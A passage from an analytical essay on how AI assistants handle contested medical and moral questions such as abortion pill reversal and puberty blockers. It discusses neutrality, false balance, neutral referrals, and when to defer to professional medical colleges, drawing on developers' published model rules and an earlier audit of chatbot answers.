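Splitting the question also limits the influence of its wording. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, tells the assistant not to change the facts to suit the way someone phrases an objective question (OpenAI, 2025). A father who asks how to stop a clinic from harming his daughter and a mother who asks how to get her son lifesaving care should hear the same facts about bone density. They may need different referrals, since they want different help. If the 15-year-old were asking, the assistant would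 also need to consider who else to involve. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the under-18 principles that OpenAI added in December 2025 encourage involving parents and other trusted adults or professionals when there are credible risks.

Some questions, such as "Is mifepristone safe?", are harder to divide into fact and judgement. The rate of serious complications is a fact, but "safe" also implies a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so people who agree on the rate can still disagree about whether the drug is safe. An assistant can give the rate and compare it with a familiar risk.

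Some philosophers would object that nobody can fully separate facts from values, because researchers decide what to measure partly by what they think matters. A study of puberty blockers that measures only bone density will leave readers with a different impression from one that measures only distress, even if both are accurate. This is a good reason to say which outcomes a study measured, but it doesn't make the results a matter of opinion.

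### Why neutrality suits the moral parts

A family doctor with firm views on abortion affects the patients of one practice, and a nearby doctor may hold the opposite view. But a few companies run the AI assistants that hundreds of millions of people consult. If one of those companies gave its assistant a view on abortion, millions of people would hear that view, most without having chosen to.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends neutrality by arguing that without it, the company would be ruling on morality at a very broad level, which its engineers have no special claim to do. The Model Spec adds that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy.

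Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues. On Election Day, politics came up in about 10%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information. In the October sample, people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. But requests for help comparing or choosing between options were far more common for judicial races and ballot measures, where voters usually know little about the choices. A parent choosing a clinic also knows little about the options, so an assistant's leanings could matter more in that choice than in a well-known race.

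This argument for neutrality doesn't assume that all moral views are equally good. A woman certain that abortion is wrong and a woman certain that banning it is wrong can both prefer a reticent assistant, because neither controls the company that makes the assistant, and the company's owners could change their minds. Partisan assistants would also tend to sort users by their views, and people who left for one that shared their view of abortion might also get worse information about ectopic pregnancy.

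Neutrality still has a moral downside. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child, or that a ban will kill women, may see an even-handed answer as a failure to speak up. OpenAI concedes that its rule may keep the assistant neutral on things some people consider morally wrong. Neutrality is much harder to defend when it replaces a correct statement about progesterone than when it keeps a company from spreading its moral opinion at enormous scale. A vague answer about progesterone does more harm the more people receive it.

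### What developers' published rules say

OpenAI's rules make most of this distinction. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the assistant to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally give relevant context without taking a stance. It should, however, say that fundamental human rights violations such as slavery are wrong. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists, and says that refusing to discuss a polarising topic is a form of agenda.

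One of the Spec's examples comes close to gender medicine. A user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful. In the approved reply, the assistant cites major medical bodies, which have found that the practice lacks scientific validity, and adds that it is criticising the practice, not any religion or group. So OpenAI lets medical bodies' findings settle a factual question even when the subject is political.

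The rules are less clear about how much space a minority view should get. OpenAI asks the assistant to allocate attention according to both "level of acceptance and evidential support", but how widely a claim is accepted may not match the strength of its evidence. A reader commenting on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about an earlier version of the spec, calls OpenAI's approach "well-intentioned but crude" and would rather train the assistant to be acutely aware of the difference between facts and values.

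OpenAI replaced the 2025 edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company reorganised it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He also reports a longer discussion of ambiguous requests, which the model should answer by covering all the likely meanings if it can. The audited question about changing one's mind after taking mifepristone is one such request. OpenAI's release notes list an August 2026 update that clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. "How do I reverse the abortion pill?" contains such a premise because it assumes that a proven method exists.

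Anthropic gives its model Claude similar guidance in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which it calls the final authority on its vision for the model. It asks Claude to be even-handed, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to be factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that Claude might not always live up to it.

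Google's published overview of its Gemini app describes an assistant that offers multiple perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. In instructions published in May 2025, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. On a medical referral, that could lead Grok to discount a professional college that the other assistants would trust. Whether it should depends on how reliable the college is, which scepticism alone can't establish.

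#### Tests of even-handedness

Anthropic tests its political rules with pairs of opposing prompts, such as requests to argue for and against the same policy. A grader checks whether the model engages with both equally well. In November 2025 results reported by Fortune (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic had also told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view well enough that its holders would recognise it as their own.

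Scores have risen since. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reached 99% in October 2026. The site also tried 36 pairs of its own on two of those models, and an outside grader found between 34 and 36 of the pairs even-handed. With so few pairs the margin of error is wide, but the result also suggests high even-handedness.

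These tests measure symmetry, not accuracy. A model that wrote equally polished essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would get full marks for that pair. An essay test also doesn't show which clinic the model names when someone needs one.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation and on regulated advice, which includes medical advice. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions. Developers have since replaced those models, but the results suggest that an assistant can be good at balancing political views and weaker at giving medical advice, and a question about puberty blockers requires both.

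### The US order on federal purchases

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

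In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. It also told them to ask vendors for a way for users to report bad outputs and for documentation, such as a model's acceptable-use policy and a description of its design. The order doesn't govern what a chatbot tells the public, but a company that sells to both the government and the public has a reason to train one model for both.

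The two principles fit the split between facts and values quite well on paper, but the order's examples cause difficulty. It lists "transgenderism" among objectionable concepts, so a federal buyer might see a model as ideological if it describes blockers as "gender-affirming care". Critics say an order that names only one camp's ideas isn't neutral. Supporters would say that models had already adopted that camp's vocabulary as their default, and that the order names the bias it is meant to correct.

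Both complaints are partly valid, because each side uses loaded terms. The US health department has used "sex-rejecting procedures" for treatments that clinics call "gender-affirming". In answering the parent's question, an assistant can avoid both terms by naming the drugs and the condition doctors prescribe them for.

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* concluded that Anthropic, too, was adjusting its model to current US political demands. It noted that the answers the company rewards as neutral can include lines about "the importance of traditional values and institutions". A conservative could answer that a model which never mentioned such values was already slanted. Neither reading helps a parent understand puberty blockers, which is one more reason to keep the politics of neutrality out of the factual part of an answer.

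### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when one has much stronger evidence. Researchers first studied it in newspapers. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural variation, although climate scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing.

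Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read articles that argued for a link between vaccines and autism, argued against it, presented both sides, or covered an unrelated topic. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism. They were also more likely to think medical experts were divided, and that belief accounted for the link between the two-sided article and their uncertainty.

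Telling readers how many experts hold each view may not be enough to keep balanced coverage from misleading them. In the experiments in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), everyone saw a full count of how a panel of experts had divided on an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement overall and were worse at distinguishing lopsided issues from evenly divided ones.

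Koehler's result is a concern for anyone who designs referrals. An assistant might write that the main colleges advise against abortion pill reversal, then list an abortion provider's hotline directly above the reversal helpline. Each side gets one entry in the list, and readers may remember that better than the sentence about the colleges. The experiments used news-style comments, not phone numbers, so the effect on referrals is a guess, but testing it would be inexpensive. The audited answers that called reversal merely "debated" left out even the count of expert opinion.

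An assistant would help by stating the weight of evidence first and explaining it briefly. A woman learns more from "No good trial has shown that progesterone works after mifepristone" than from "experts disagree". If the assistant then mentions the supporters' view, it can explain the basis for that view.

The charge of false balance is also easy to misuse, because it is justified only if the person making it already knows the evidence is unequal. An assistant that applied it to every dissenting doctor would hide real disputes, such as the one over puberty blockers, on which national health authorities disagree. The public also doesn't fully share developers' views on these questions. When OpenAI collected people's views on its Model Spec in 2025, their preferences differed from it mainly on a few subjects, including political content and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracies.

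### Moral disagreements presented as science

The opposite mistake is to treat a moral disagreement as though evidence had settled it. Pielke (2007), in *The Honest Broker*, compares two imaginary groups. One is in a building when a tornado approaches. Everyone wants to live, so they can use a reliable forecast to decide what to do. The other is deciding whether to allow abortion, and more science won't lead its members to agree, because they disagree about what matters. Pielke calls it stealth issue advocacy when experts claim to be reporting science while promoting a political choice.

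Both camps in the abortion dispute do this. Opponents of abortion cite *The Scientific Consensus on When a Human's Life Begins* (Jacobs, 2021), which reported that 96% of 5,577 biologists affirmed that a human life begins at fertilisation. Critics dispute the survey's wording and sample. But even if the figure is right and a human organism comes into existence at fertilisation, people could still disagree about whether an embryo has a right to life that outweighs a woman's claim over her body.

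On the other side, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) calls abortion an essential part of health care. ACOG has expertise on how safe abortion is and what happens to women who can't get one. But calling it "essential" is also a judgement about which care society owes people, and obstetric training gives no special authority on that. An assistant could report the safety data as a finding and the word "essential" as ACOG's position.

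In gender medicine, a single phrase often mixes evidence with moral judgment. "The science supports affirming care" and "the science shows children need protection from these drugs" both sound like findings, but each combines a reading of the studies with a view about risk and a child's autonomy. An assistant that repeats either to a parent answers the moral question while appearing to answer only the factual one.

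### What "neutral" means for a referral

Neutrality about an argument is fairly easy to picture, but a neutral referral is harder to define because the assistant has to name somebody or nobody. Developers who promise neutrality could mean any of four things, which lead to different answers. Suppose the parent lives in England.

| Meaning of "neutral" | Reply to "who can we see?" | What can go wrong |
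|---|---|---|
| List both sides | Mermaids, a charity that supports transgender children, and the Bayswater Support Group, whose parents are wary of medical transition | Neither is a clinic that can assess the child |
| List neither | "Speak to a professional you trust" | The family has to search alone |
| Apply the same test to both | The family doctor, who can involve a paediatrician or child mental health team | The results may all seem to favour one camp |
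| Give what the user asked for | Whatever service the parent wants, once the assistant has found out | The law or the child's safety may rule it out |

Listing both sides is the worst option here, although it looks the fairest. The two groups might help a parent who wants to talk to other families, but this parent asked whom to see about a drug. The assistant would be treating a request for a medical appointment as a debate, and both referrals would be to the wrong kind of service.

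Leaving out both sides' referrals works when there is an uncontroversial first contact, such as the family doctor in England. Otherwise, it amounts to a polite refusal and does little to help a woman who has taken mifepristone.

Applying the same test to both sides means choosing the criteria before looking at the candidates. For the parent, they might be whether the service has qualified staff, sees 15-year-olds, operates legally and is open about its aims. A pregnancy centre and an abortion clinic would also be judged by the same criteria, but the results can still favour one side. If the user wants an abortion, no pregnancy centre will pass, and if she wants free baby clothes, an abortion clinic probably won't. Critics may call either result biased, so the developer needs to be able to show them the test. The criteria can also be biased. For example, "offers the full range of reproductive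 services" would exclude every pregnancy centre in advance, even for women who want one.

Giving users what they asked for respects their values most directly, and it would have avoided the complaint about ChatGPT's answer to a request for a pregnancy centre. In the new Spec text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. But the parent in the example hasn't said whether she wants a prescriber, a second opinion or a therapist. Limits also apply to some requests, such as those for a prescriber where the law forbids the treatment, or for a therapist who promises to change a child's identity.

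An assistant can sensibly start by working out what the user is asking for, then apply the same test to every organisation that might provide it. It can list organisations from both camps when the user is undecided and each offers something she could use, but it should say what each one does and whether it has a moral or political aim. The honesty rule in OpenAI's 2025 Spec supports this disclosure, since it counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding as a lie by omission.

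The Spec gives little guidance on choosing among services. In one example, a user asks for estate agents in Plano, Texas, and the approved answer lists those who "seem to have the most online presence". OpenAI wrote the example to show that business contact details aren't private, so it would be unfair to read it as a rule for choosing clinics. But an assistant that generalised from it would favour whichever side publishes more pages, and neutral language in the rest of the answer wouldn't correct that.

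### Whether full neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that no assistant can be completely neutral. Its training text has political leanings, its developers choose what to reward, and its users interpret the answers through their own politics. Even deciding which views are reasonable enough to include means taking a position. They add that full neutrality wouldn't always be desirable. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose ways to approximate it.

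Some neutrality techniques apply to a single answer. The assistant can refuse, avoid the contested part, present a range of reasonable views, or be open about its slant. Other techniques apply to the whole system, such as checking that it treats comparable questions alike. Neutrality can also be considered across the market, where people can choose among assistants with different outlooks.

A referral can't be completely neutral, because a list of two organisations has to put one first and leave others out, and somebody has to decide whether to write "pregnancy centre" or "crisis pregnancy centre". Having a variety of assistants to choose from helps less here than it might with political essays, because people can discount an opinion from an assistant with a known slant, but it is too late to discount a referral after they have called the number.

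One reply is that the impossibility of neutrality matters less than it sounds. No judge is perfectly impartial, but people still distinguish fair judges from corrupt ones. An assistant that calls Planned Parenthood unbiased and attaches warnings only to pregnancy centres could easily treat them more alike, and "neutrality is impossible" would be a bad excuse for not doing so. Fisher and colleagues would agree, since they want developers to approximate neutrality. The remaining disagreement is over how to measure how close an assistant comes to it.

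*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes measuring neutrality by "maximum equal approval": as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Suppose that 95% of abortion-rights supporters and 40% of opponents approve of one answer, while 60% of each group approve of another. The first has the higher average, but only the second meets the condition of equal approval. Stray rejects the idea that a neutral machine should have no effect on what people believe, because it would have to lie to stop them from changing their minds. He also considers accuracy insufficient, because a speaker can deceive people with true facts.

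The definition gives developers something to test without requiring anyone to agree with the answer, but it could still make answers less accurate. If many supporters of abortion pill reversal thought it unfair to mention that no good trial supports the treatment, a developer could raise their approval by deleting that sentence. It is safer to settle the factual and legal statements first, on the evidence, and then ask people from both camps whether the moral considerations, the vocabulary, and the description of each listed organisation are fair.

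## Deferring to professional colleges

Stating the medical facts before the moral considerations only helps if the assistant takes its facts from a reliable source. The simplest rule is to defer to the main professional college of the specialty. This rule would have improved most of the abortion-reversal answers that Campaign for Accountability criticised. But an assistant that applies it carelessly can rely on the wrong college or on a college's political statements.

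### Applying the rule

For the woman who has taken mifepristone and is reconsidering, the specialty is obstetrics and gynaecology. The assistant looks for the body that certifies or represents most of the specialists. In the United States, a separate board examines them, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) is the membership college. In *Brief of American College of Obstetricians & Gynecologists, et al* (2026), submitted to the appeals court hearing Louisiana's lawsuit over mifepristone, ACOG says it represents more than 90% of the country's board-certified obstetrician-gynaecologists.

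ACOG issued its current bulletin on medication abortion in October 2020 and reaffirmed it in 2023 without changing the text. Campaign for Accountability quotes ACOG's advice that patients who want to continue the pregnancy after taking mifepristone "should be monitored expectantly", meaning that a clinician follows the pregnancy without giving a drug to save it.

Finally, the assistant checks comparable professional bodies in other countries. The Royal College of Midwives' *'No reputable evidence' for progesterone use in 'abortion reversal', say medical organisations* (2022) announces a joint statement with the RCOG and two other British bodies. The Australian and New Zealand college of obstetricians takes the same view. Agreement across countries makes it less likely that the advice results from one country's politics or lawsuits.

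An assistant's answer can depend on which medical specialty it defers to. Mitchell (2026), in *Alternative Pediatrician Org Urges Doctors to Reject Transgenderism*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics supports gender surgery for adolescents case by case, while the American Society of Plastic Surgeons wants it delayed until adulthood. The assistant should report both positions, because both societies can fairly claim authority on the subject.

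### Why the rule often works

Specialists train under supervision for years and then must pass examinations. Goldman explains why that should matter to people who can't judge the medicine. If experts who have proved themselves through results anyone can check, such as patients who recover, train others, the trainees probably have similar knowledge. He adds that some teachers are stricter than others, so it helps to know how good the training is.

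Practising specialists also see what happens when advice is wrong. An obstetrician who manages bleeding badly will usually find out within hours, and colleagues may hear of it through a case review or a lawsuit. This feedback is much weaker for harms that take longer to appear. A paediatrician who gives poor feeding advice may never connect it with an allergy that develops years later.

A college can also examine the evidence more systematically than one doctor. The panel writing a guideline sets a question, searches for all relevant studies, rates them, and only then makes recommendations. A doctor working from memory may give too much weight to a few striking patients.

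### How guideline panels grade evidence

Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome that matters to patients, the panel rates its certainty in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have a serious risk of bias, contradict one another, concern patients or treatments other than those in question, include too few people, or seem to be missing unpublished results. It can raise the rating if the effect is very large, grows with the dose, or appears despite biases that would tend to hide it.

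The panel then decides separately whether its recommendation is strong or conditional. It weighs benefits against harms and considers how much patients' preferences vary and what the treatment costs. A conditional recommendation means that informed patients could reasonably choose differently.

Abortion pill reversal shows how the ratings work. According to Campaign for Accountability's summary of the main studies, George Delgado, the anti-abortion doctor who first proposed the treatment, reported in 2012 on six women who took progesterone after mifepristone. Four of them carried their pregnancies to term. In 2018 he published a series of 754 patients and claimed a 48% success rate. Neither study had a comparison group, so the evidence would start with a rating of low. Critics also objected that the larger study admitted only women whose ultrasound still showed a live pregnancy. This excluded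 women for whom mifepristone had already worked, which would make any treatment look more effective. A panel could reasonably lower the rating to very low.

Researchers stopped a later randomised trial in 2019 after three participants bled so heavily that they needed an ambulance. The trial had enrolled too few women to show whether progesterone works. A 2023 systematic review, which relied mostly on poor-quality data, found that pregnancies were not significantly more likely to continue when women took progesterone after mifepristone than when they took mifepristone alone. The treatment is therefore unproven, but calling it disproved would overstate the evidence.

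### Guidelines, consensus opinions and political statements

Some college publications have not been through this process. ACOG assigns an evidence level to each recommendation in its practice bulletins, but it also issues documents with titles such as "clinical consensus", "committee opinion" and "committee statement". The American Academy of Pediatrics sorts its publications into policy statements, clinical reports and technical reports. A consensus opinion records what a group of experts thinks when good studies are scarce. It can still be the best advice available, but the assistant should describe it as expert opinion.

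Even a graded bulletin contains a good deal of opinion. AAPLOG, an association of doctors who oppose abortion, cites a 2011 study of ACOG's bulletins in its *Brief for American Association of Pro-Life Obstetricians and Gynecologists and Samaritan's Purse* (2026). In that study, Wright and colleagues found that only a third of the recommendations rested on good, consistent evidence, and the rest on limited or inconsistent studies or on consensus.

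Professional colleges also make political statements, which can involve moral as well as medical judgement. In February 2025, ACOG and eleven other organisations in the field jointly called for autonomy and privacy for members and their patients. When 24 organisations joined ACOG's submission in the Supreme Court case that overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the American Medical Association described a "concrete medical consensus of opposition to abortion restriction legislation". Doctors can have a medical consensus about how a ban affects patients' health, but opposing the ban is also a moral judgement.

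A college can sound much more certain in court than in its guidance. AAPLOG points out that ACOG's bulletin rated the evidence for medication abortion by telemedicine as "limited or inconsistent", yet ACOG told the Supreme Court in 2024 that it was "safe and effective". ACOG could answer that the evidence has improved since 2020. Its 2026 submission cites a study of more than 4,450 telehealth patients in twenty states, 0.25% of whom had serious complications. It also cites a comparison in which 94.4% of telehealth patients and 93.3% of clinic patients had complete abortions. These findings are good reasons to update the bulletin, but ACOG wrote the submission to win a case, so an assistant that relies on it should look up the studies. When a college's guidance and court submissions differ, the assistant should start with the graded recommendation and its date, then mention newer studies.

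### Associations with similar names

A parent who asks what "the American paediatricians" think of puberty blockers might get the view of either of two organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 67,000 members, according to its page *About AAP*, and its full Fellows must have passed the specialty's certifying exam. The American College of Pediatricians had about 700 members in 2022, according to the Wikipedia article *American College of Pediatricians*. An assistant can't use the word "College" to identify the larger body, because the small dissenting group uses it in paediatrics and the large one uses it in obstetrics.

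The American College of Pediatricians says in a recruitment flyer that paediatricians created it in 2002 out of concern that "social consensus and political correctness", rather than sound research, were driving many medical organisations' recommendations. According to the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *American College of Pediatricians*, the College bases its policies on "scientific truth within a framework of ethical absolutes", and its founders cared especially about the sanctity of life from conception and the mother-father family. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group that opposes the College's position on gay parents, says the College had about 60 founders.

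Certified paediatricians can vote in the College, and people with no medical training can join as non-voting "Friends". The College tells applicants on its membership page to review and agree with its mission and vision first. This is an ordinary requirement for a group with a cause, but it makes members' agreement about abortion partly a condition of joining. The College publishes position statements, and in 2026 it launched a campaign urging 67,000 paediatricians to reject gender-transition treatment for minors. The Academy publishes clinical reports and a childhood vaccination schedule along with its own political positions.

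The American Association of Pro-Life Obstetricians and Gynecologists (AAPLOG) began in 1973 as a special interest group inside the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) and kept that status until 2013. AAPLOG says it formed because ACOG's leaders had committed the college to elective abortion without consulting the members. It now has about 8,000 medical professionals as members and says its purpose is to give doctors an evidence-based case for protecting both the pregnant woman and her unborn child. ACOG has about 60,000 members, according to PolitiFact, and says it is committed to ensuring access to obstetric and gynaecological care, including abortion.

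AAPLOG issues a numbered "Practice Guideline" on reversing mifepristone with progesterone, and AAPLOG (2019) calls reversal "a medically sound choice". An assistant searching for an obstetricians' practice guideline on the subject could mistake AAPLOG's document for the specialty's main guidance.

To avoid this, the assistant can check an association's full name, what share of specialists in the field it represents, and whether its members must share a moral position. It should apply the same checks to groups that support abortion. For example, one of the four signatories of the British statement on reversal was the British Society of Abortion Care Providers.

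### How much a second college adds

An assistant should not simply count the colleges that agree, because Goldman's argument about copied opinions applies to colleges too. Once college A has endorsed a claim, college B's endorsement multiplies the odds only by how much more likely that endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let H be the claim that progesterone does not help after mifepristone. Suppose H starts at even odds, and college A would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A's endorsement then triples the odds, which raises the probability of H to 75%. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of B's agreement for three ways B might work.

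| How college B reaches its view | B endorses H, given that A has | B multiplies the odds by | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the studies separately | 90% if true, 30% if false | 3 | 90% |
| Starts from A's text and checks parts of it | 95% if true, 76% if false | 1.25 | 79% |
| Copies A | 95% either way | 1 | 75% |

If college B copies college A's position, it adds no evidence, even if it has as many members and its statement looks as authoritative. Goldman says B can read A's reasons and still add evidence, for example by looking for objections that A missed and agreeing only after answering them. He also says that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose members follow the same leaders.

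The Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners' *Advice on 'abortion reversal'* says that the college "upholds views by other medical Colleges". The college's longer advice to members lists the Australian and New Zealand obstetricians, the British joint statement and ACOG. The New Zealand College of Midwives (2024) then cites the general practitioners' advice along with most of the same statements. An assistant that counted each of these as a separate review would greatly overestimate the evidence. The British joint statement comes from four organisations, but it is closer to one opinion than four.

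ACOG and the RCOG seem more independent of each other. In the study that AAPLOG cites, only 28% of ACOG's recommendations matched the RCOG's. AAPLOG uses this figure to question ACOG's reliability, but it also suggests that the two colleges don't simply copy each other, so their agreement is stronger evidence. They may still depend on the same few studies, and reviewing the evidence separately can't make up for missing trials.

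Some philosophers dispute parts of this argument. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions sometimes add something. This is plausible partly because colleges choose whom to follow. If the New Zealand general practitioners know enough to recognise careful work by obstetricians, their endorsement is some evidence that the work was careful. Barnett proposes asking whether anyone should have expected the agreement in advance, since two opinions that were certain to match are worth only as much as one. By this test, AAPLOG's support for reversal adds little to that of other anti-abortion groups. AAPLOG points out that ACOG's support for abortion access is just as predictable, and says it knows of no case in which ACOG has backed an abortion regulation in court.

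### When colleges have changed their advice

Opponents of deference can point to bad advice from respectable colleges. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergies to avoid giving them peanuts until the age of three. It withdrew the advice in 2008 because the evidence didn't support it. The LEAP trial, published in 2015, followed 640 high-risk infants. Among those who showed no sensitivity to peanut at the start, 13.7% of the children who avoided peanuts had a peanut allergy at age five, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them regularly. The original advice may therefore have caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent, and the Academy now supports early introduction.

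The American College of Physicians made a similar mistake about hormone therapy. In 1992 it told doctors that hormones were likely to benefit women past menopause who had heart disease or were at high risk of it. In 2002 researchers stopped a large trial of combined hormone therapy early because the women taking it had more breast cancer. They also had more heart disease than women taking a placebo.

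Defenders of deference can reply that the evidence was weak in both cases and that readers would have known this from an evidence grade. Researchers within mainstream medicine also found the errors, and the colleges changed their advice. Still, parents who followed the Academy in 2001 couldn't benefit from a trial published in 2015. An assistant can reduce this risk by giving the date and strength of a recommendation and checking for newer trials, but it will sometimes repeat a mistake that nobody has found yet. Deference should be compared with whatever other source the assistant would have used, and a few famous errors can't show that dissenting groups did better overall.

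A college sometimes changes its position without any new trial. AAPLOG recounts that ACOG's 1959 manual accepted abortion only when the pregnancy threatened the woman's life, and that by the early 1970s the college had stopped distinguishing between therapeutic and other abortions. AAPLOG sees this as ideology replacing science. ACOG's defenders could say that doctors had come to respect women's own decisions. The change was largely about values, so an assistant shouldn't present either policy as a scientific finding.

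### Politics, income and private dissent

AAPLOG cites a 2025 study in which Knudsen and colleagues classified the vast majority of ACOG's 37 policy statements from 2016 to 2023 as liberal and none as conservative. AAPLOG also objects that two doctors who perform abortions and call for activism helped write ACOG's bulletin on abortion pills. People who carry out a procedure often know the most about it; heart specialists, for example, write the guidance on heart surgery. But readers can't easily tell how such authors handled conflicting evidence, so a college should name them and have outsiders review the text. A political leaning is a reason to check ACOG's complication rates against sources that don't share it, but it doesn't make the rates wrong.

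Colleges also promote their members' interests. The Academy's *Strategic Plan Vision* includes a promise to "fix chronic underpayment" in paediatrics. AAPLOG argues that abortion income partly explains ACOG's position, but it also notes that more than 80% of obstetrician-gynaecologists don't perform abortions, which makes this argument less convincing.

Self-interest is a bigger problem when a medical association advises patients on which other practitioners to see. For years the American Medical Association considered it unethical for doctors to work with chiropractors, which discouraged referrals. Chiropractors sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the association had organised an illegal boycott. As AAPLOG notes, the judges cited its "systematic, long-term wrongdoing" and doubted that concern for scientific method was its real motive. An assistant can trust a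 college's account of a drug and still be more careful when the college warns patients away from its members' competitors.

A published consensus may also hide disagreement. AAPLOG quotes Hector Chapa, who resigned from ACOG's board and complained that such bodies had become "primary political organizations with medical undertones". AAPLOG also says that ACOG has stopped it from exhibiting at ACOG conferences and declined to debate it. Mitchell reports that the leaders of the American College of Pediatricians believe most paediatricians privately oppose gender treatment for minors but fear for their jobs. Nobody can check that claim without a confidential survey. Official votes don't show what most members think either. AAP News reports 98% approval for a resolution at the Academy's 2025 leadership conference, but only 192 members were eligible to vote. Colleges could publish the vote on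 each recommendation along with a minority report. Until they do, an assistant can say that a college recommends something, but not that nearly all its members agree.

The assistant can find some of the dissent in public sources. Christian Today's *The truth about abortion pill reversal treatment*, written by supporters of the treatment, quotes an investigation by Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, as concluding that "there may be a treatment benefit". Pregnancy Help News' *ACOG guidance admits APR mechanism works* argues that ACOG's own clinical guidance supports the idea behind the treatment. It points to DMPA, a contraceptive injection similar to progesterone, which may make mifepristone slightly less effective when a woman receives both together. ACOG replies, in a passage quoted by The Blaze, that this does not show that DMPA reverses an abortion. Giving a hormone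 with mifepristone also tests something different from giving progesterone afterwards. These objections don't prove that the treatment works, but they are a good reason to call it "unproven" rather than repeat the British colleges' "no reputable evidence".

### What deference would have changed in the audits

If the assistants in Campaign for Accountability's audit had followed the colleges, all ten answers could have told the woman to contact whoever prescribed her pills and ask about monitoring. They would have said that the main colleges advise against progesterone. Perplexity wrote only that the treatment's effectiveness and safety are "debated". The answers could also have warned her that stopping after mifepristone may carry a risk of heavy bleeding, whether or not she takes progesterone. The five answers that gave only Heartbeat's number would have offered her another way to get care.

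The same rule would have done little to prevent many of the other failures. Obstetricians' treatment guidelines don't list which German counselling centres issue certificates, so a chatbot could follow them and still send a woman who needs a certificate to Caritas, which doesn't issue them. The guidelines also wouldn't help a user find the nearest pregnancy centre.

Even good advice from a college can leave a woman with no one to call. "Contact your prescriber" is little use if the clinic is closed for the night or she ordered the pills from abroad. Health New Zealand's *'Abortion pill reversal'* repeats the obstetricians' view, then directs readers to DECIDE, the national abortion telehealth service, or to their own abortion provider. An assistant answering a woman in Virginia has no national public service like DECIDE to name, so it has to find a local provider and check it separately.

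## When governments and professional bodies disagree

Official sources in the United States now disagree about which vaccines a baby needs, so an assistant whose developer tells it to trust official sources still has to choose between them. Each side has legal standing or a large membership, unlike the small associations that dissent from the main colleges, so the assistant can't choose by checking who represents the specialty. American and foreign authorities also disagree about paracetamol in pregnancy and about gender medicine for minors.

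### Childhood vaccines in the United States

Before 2025, American parents seldom had to choose between official vaccine schedules. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, reviewed the studies and voted on each vaccine. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then decided whether to adopt the panel's advice, and most states relied on that decision.

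Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, changed both the panel and the schedule. Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026), written by the staff who do research for Congress, gives most of the dates:

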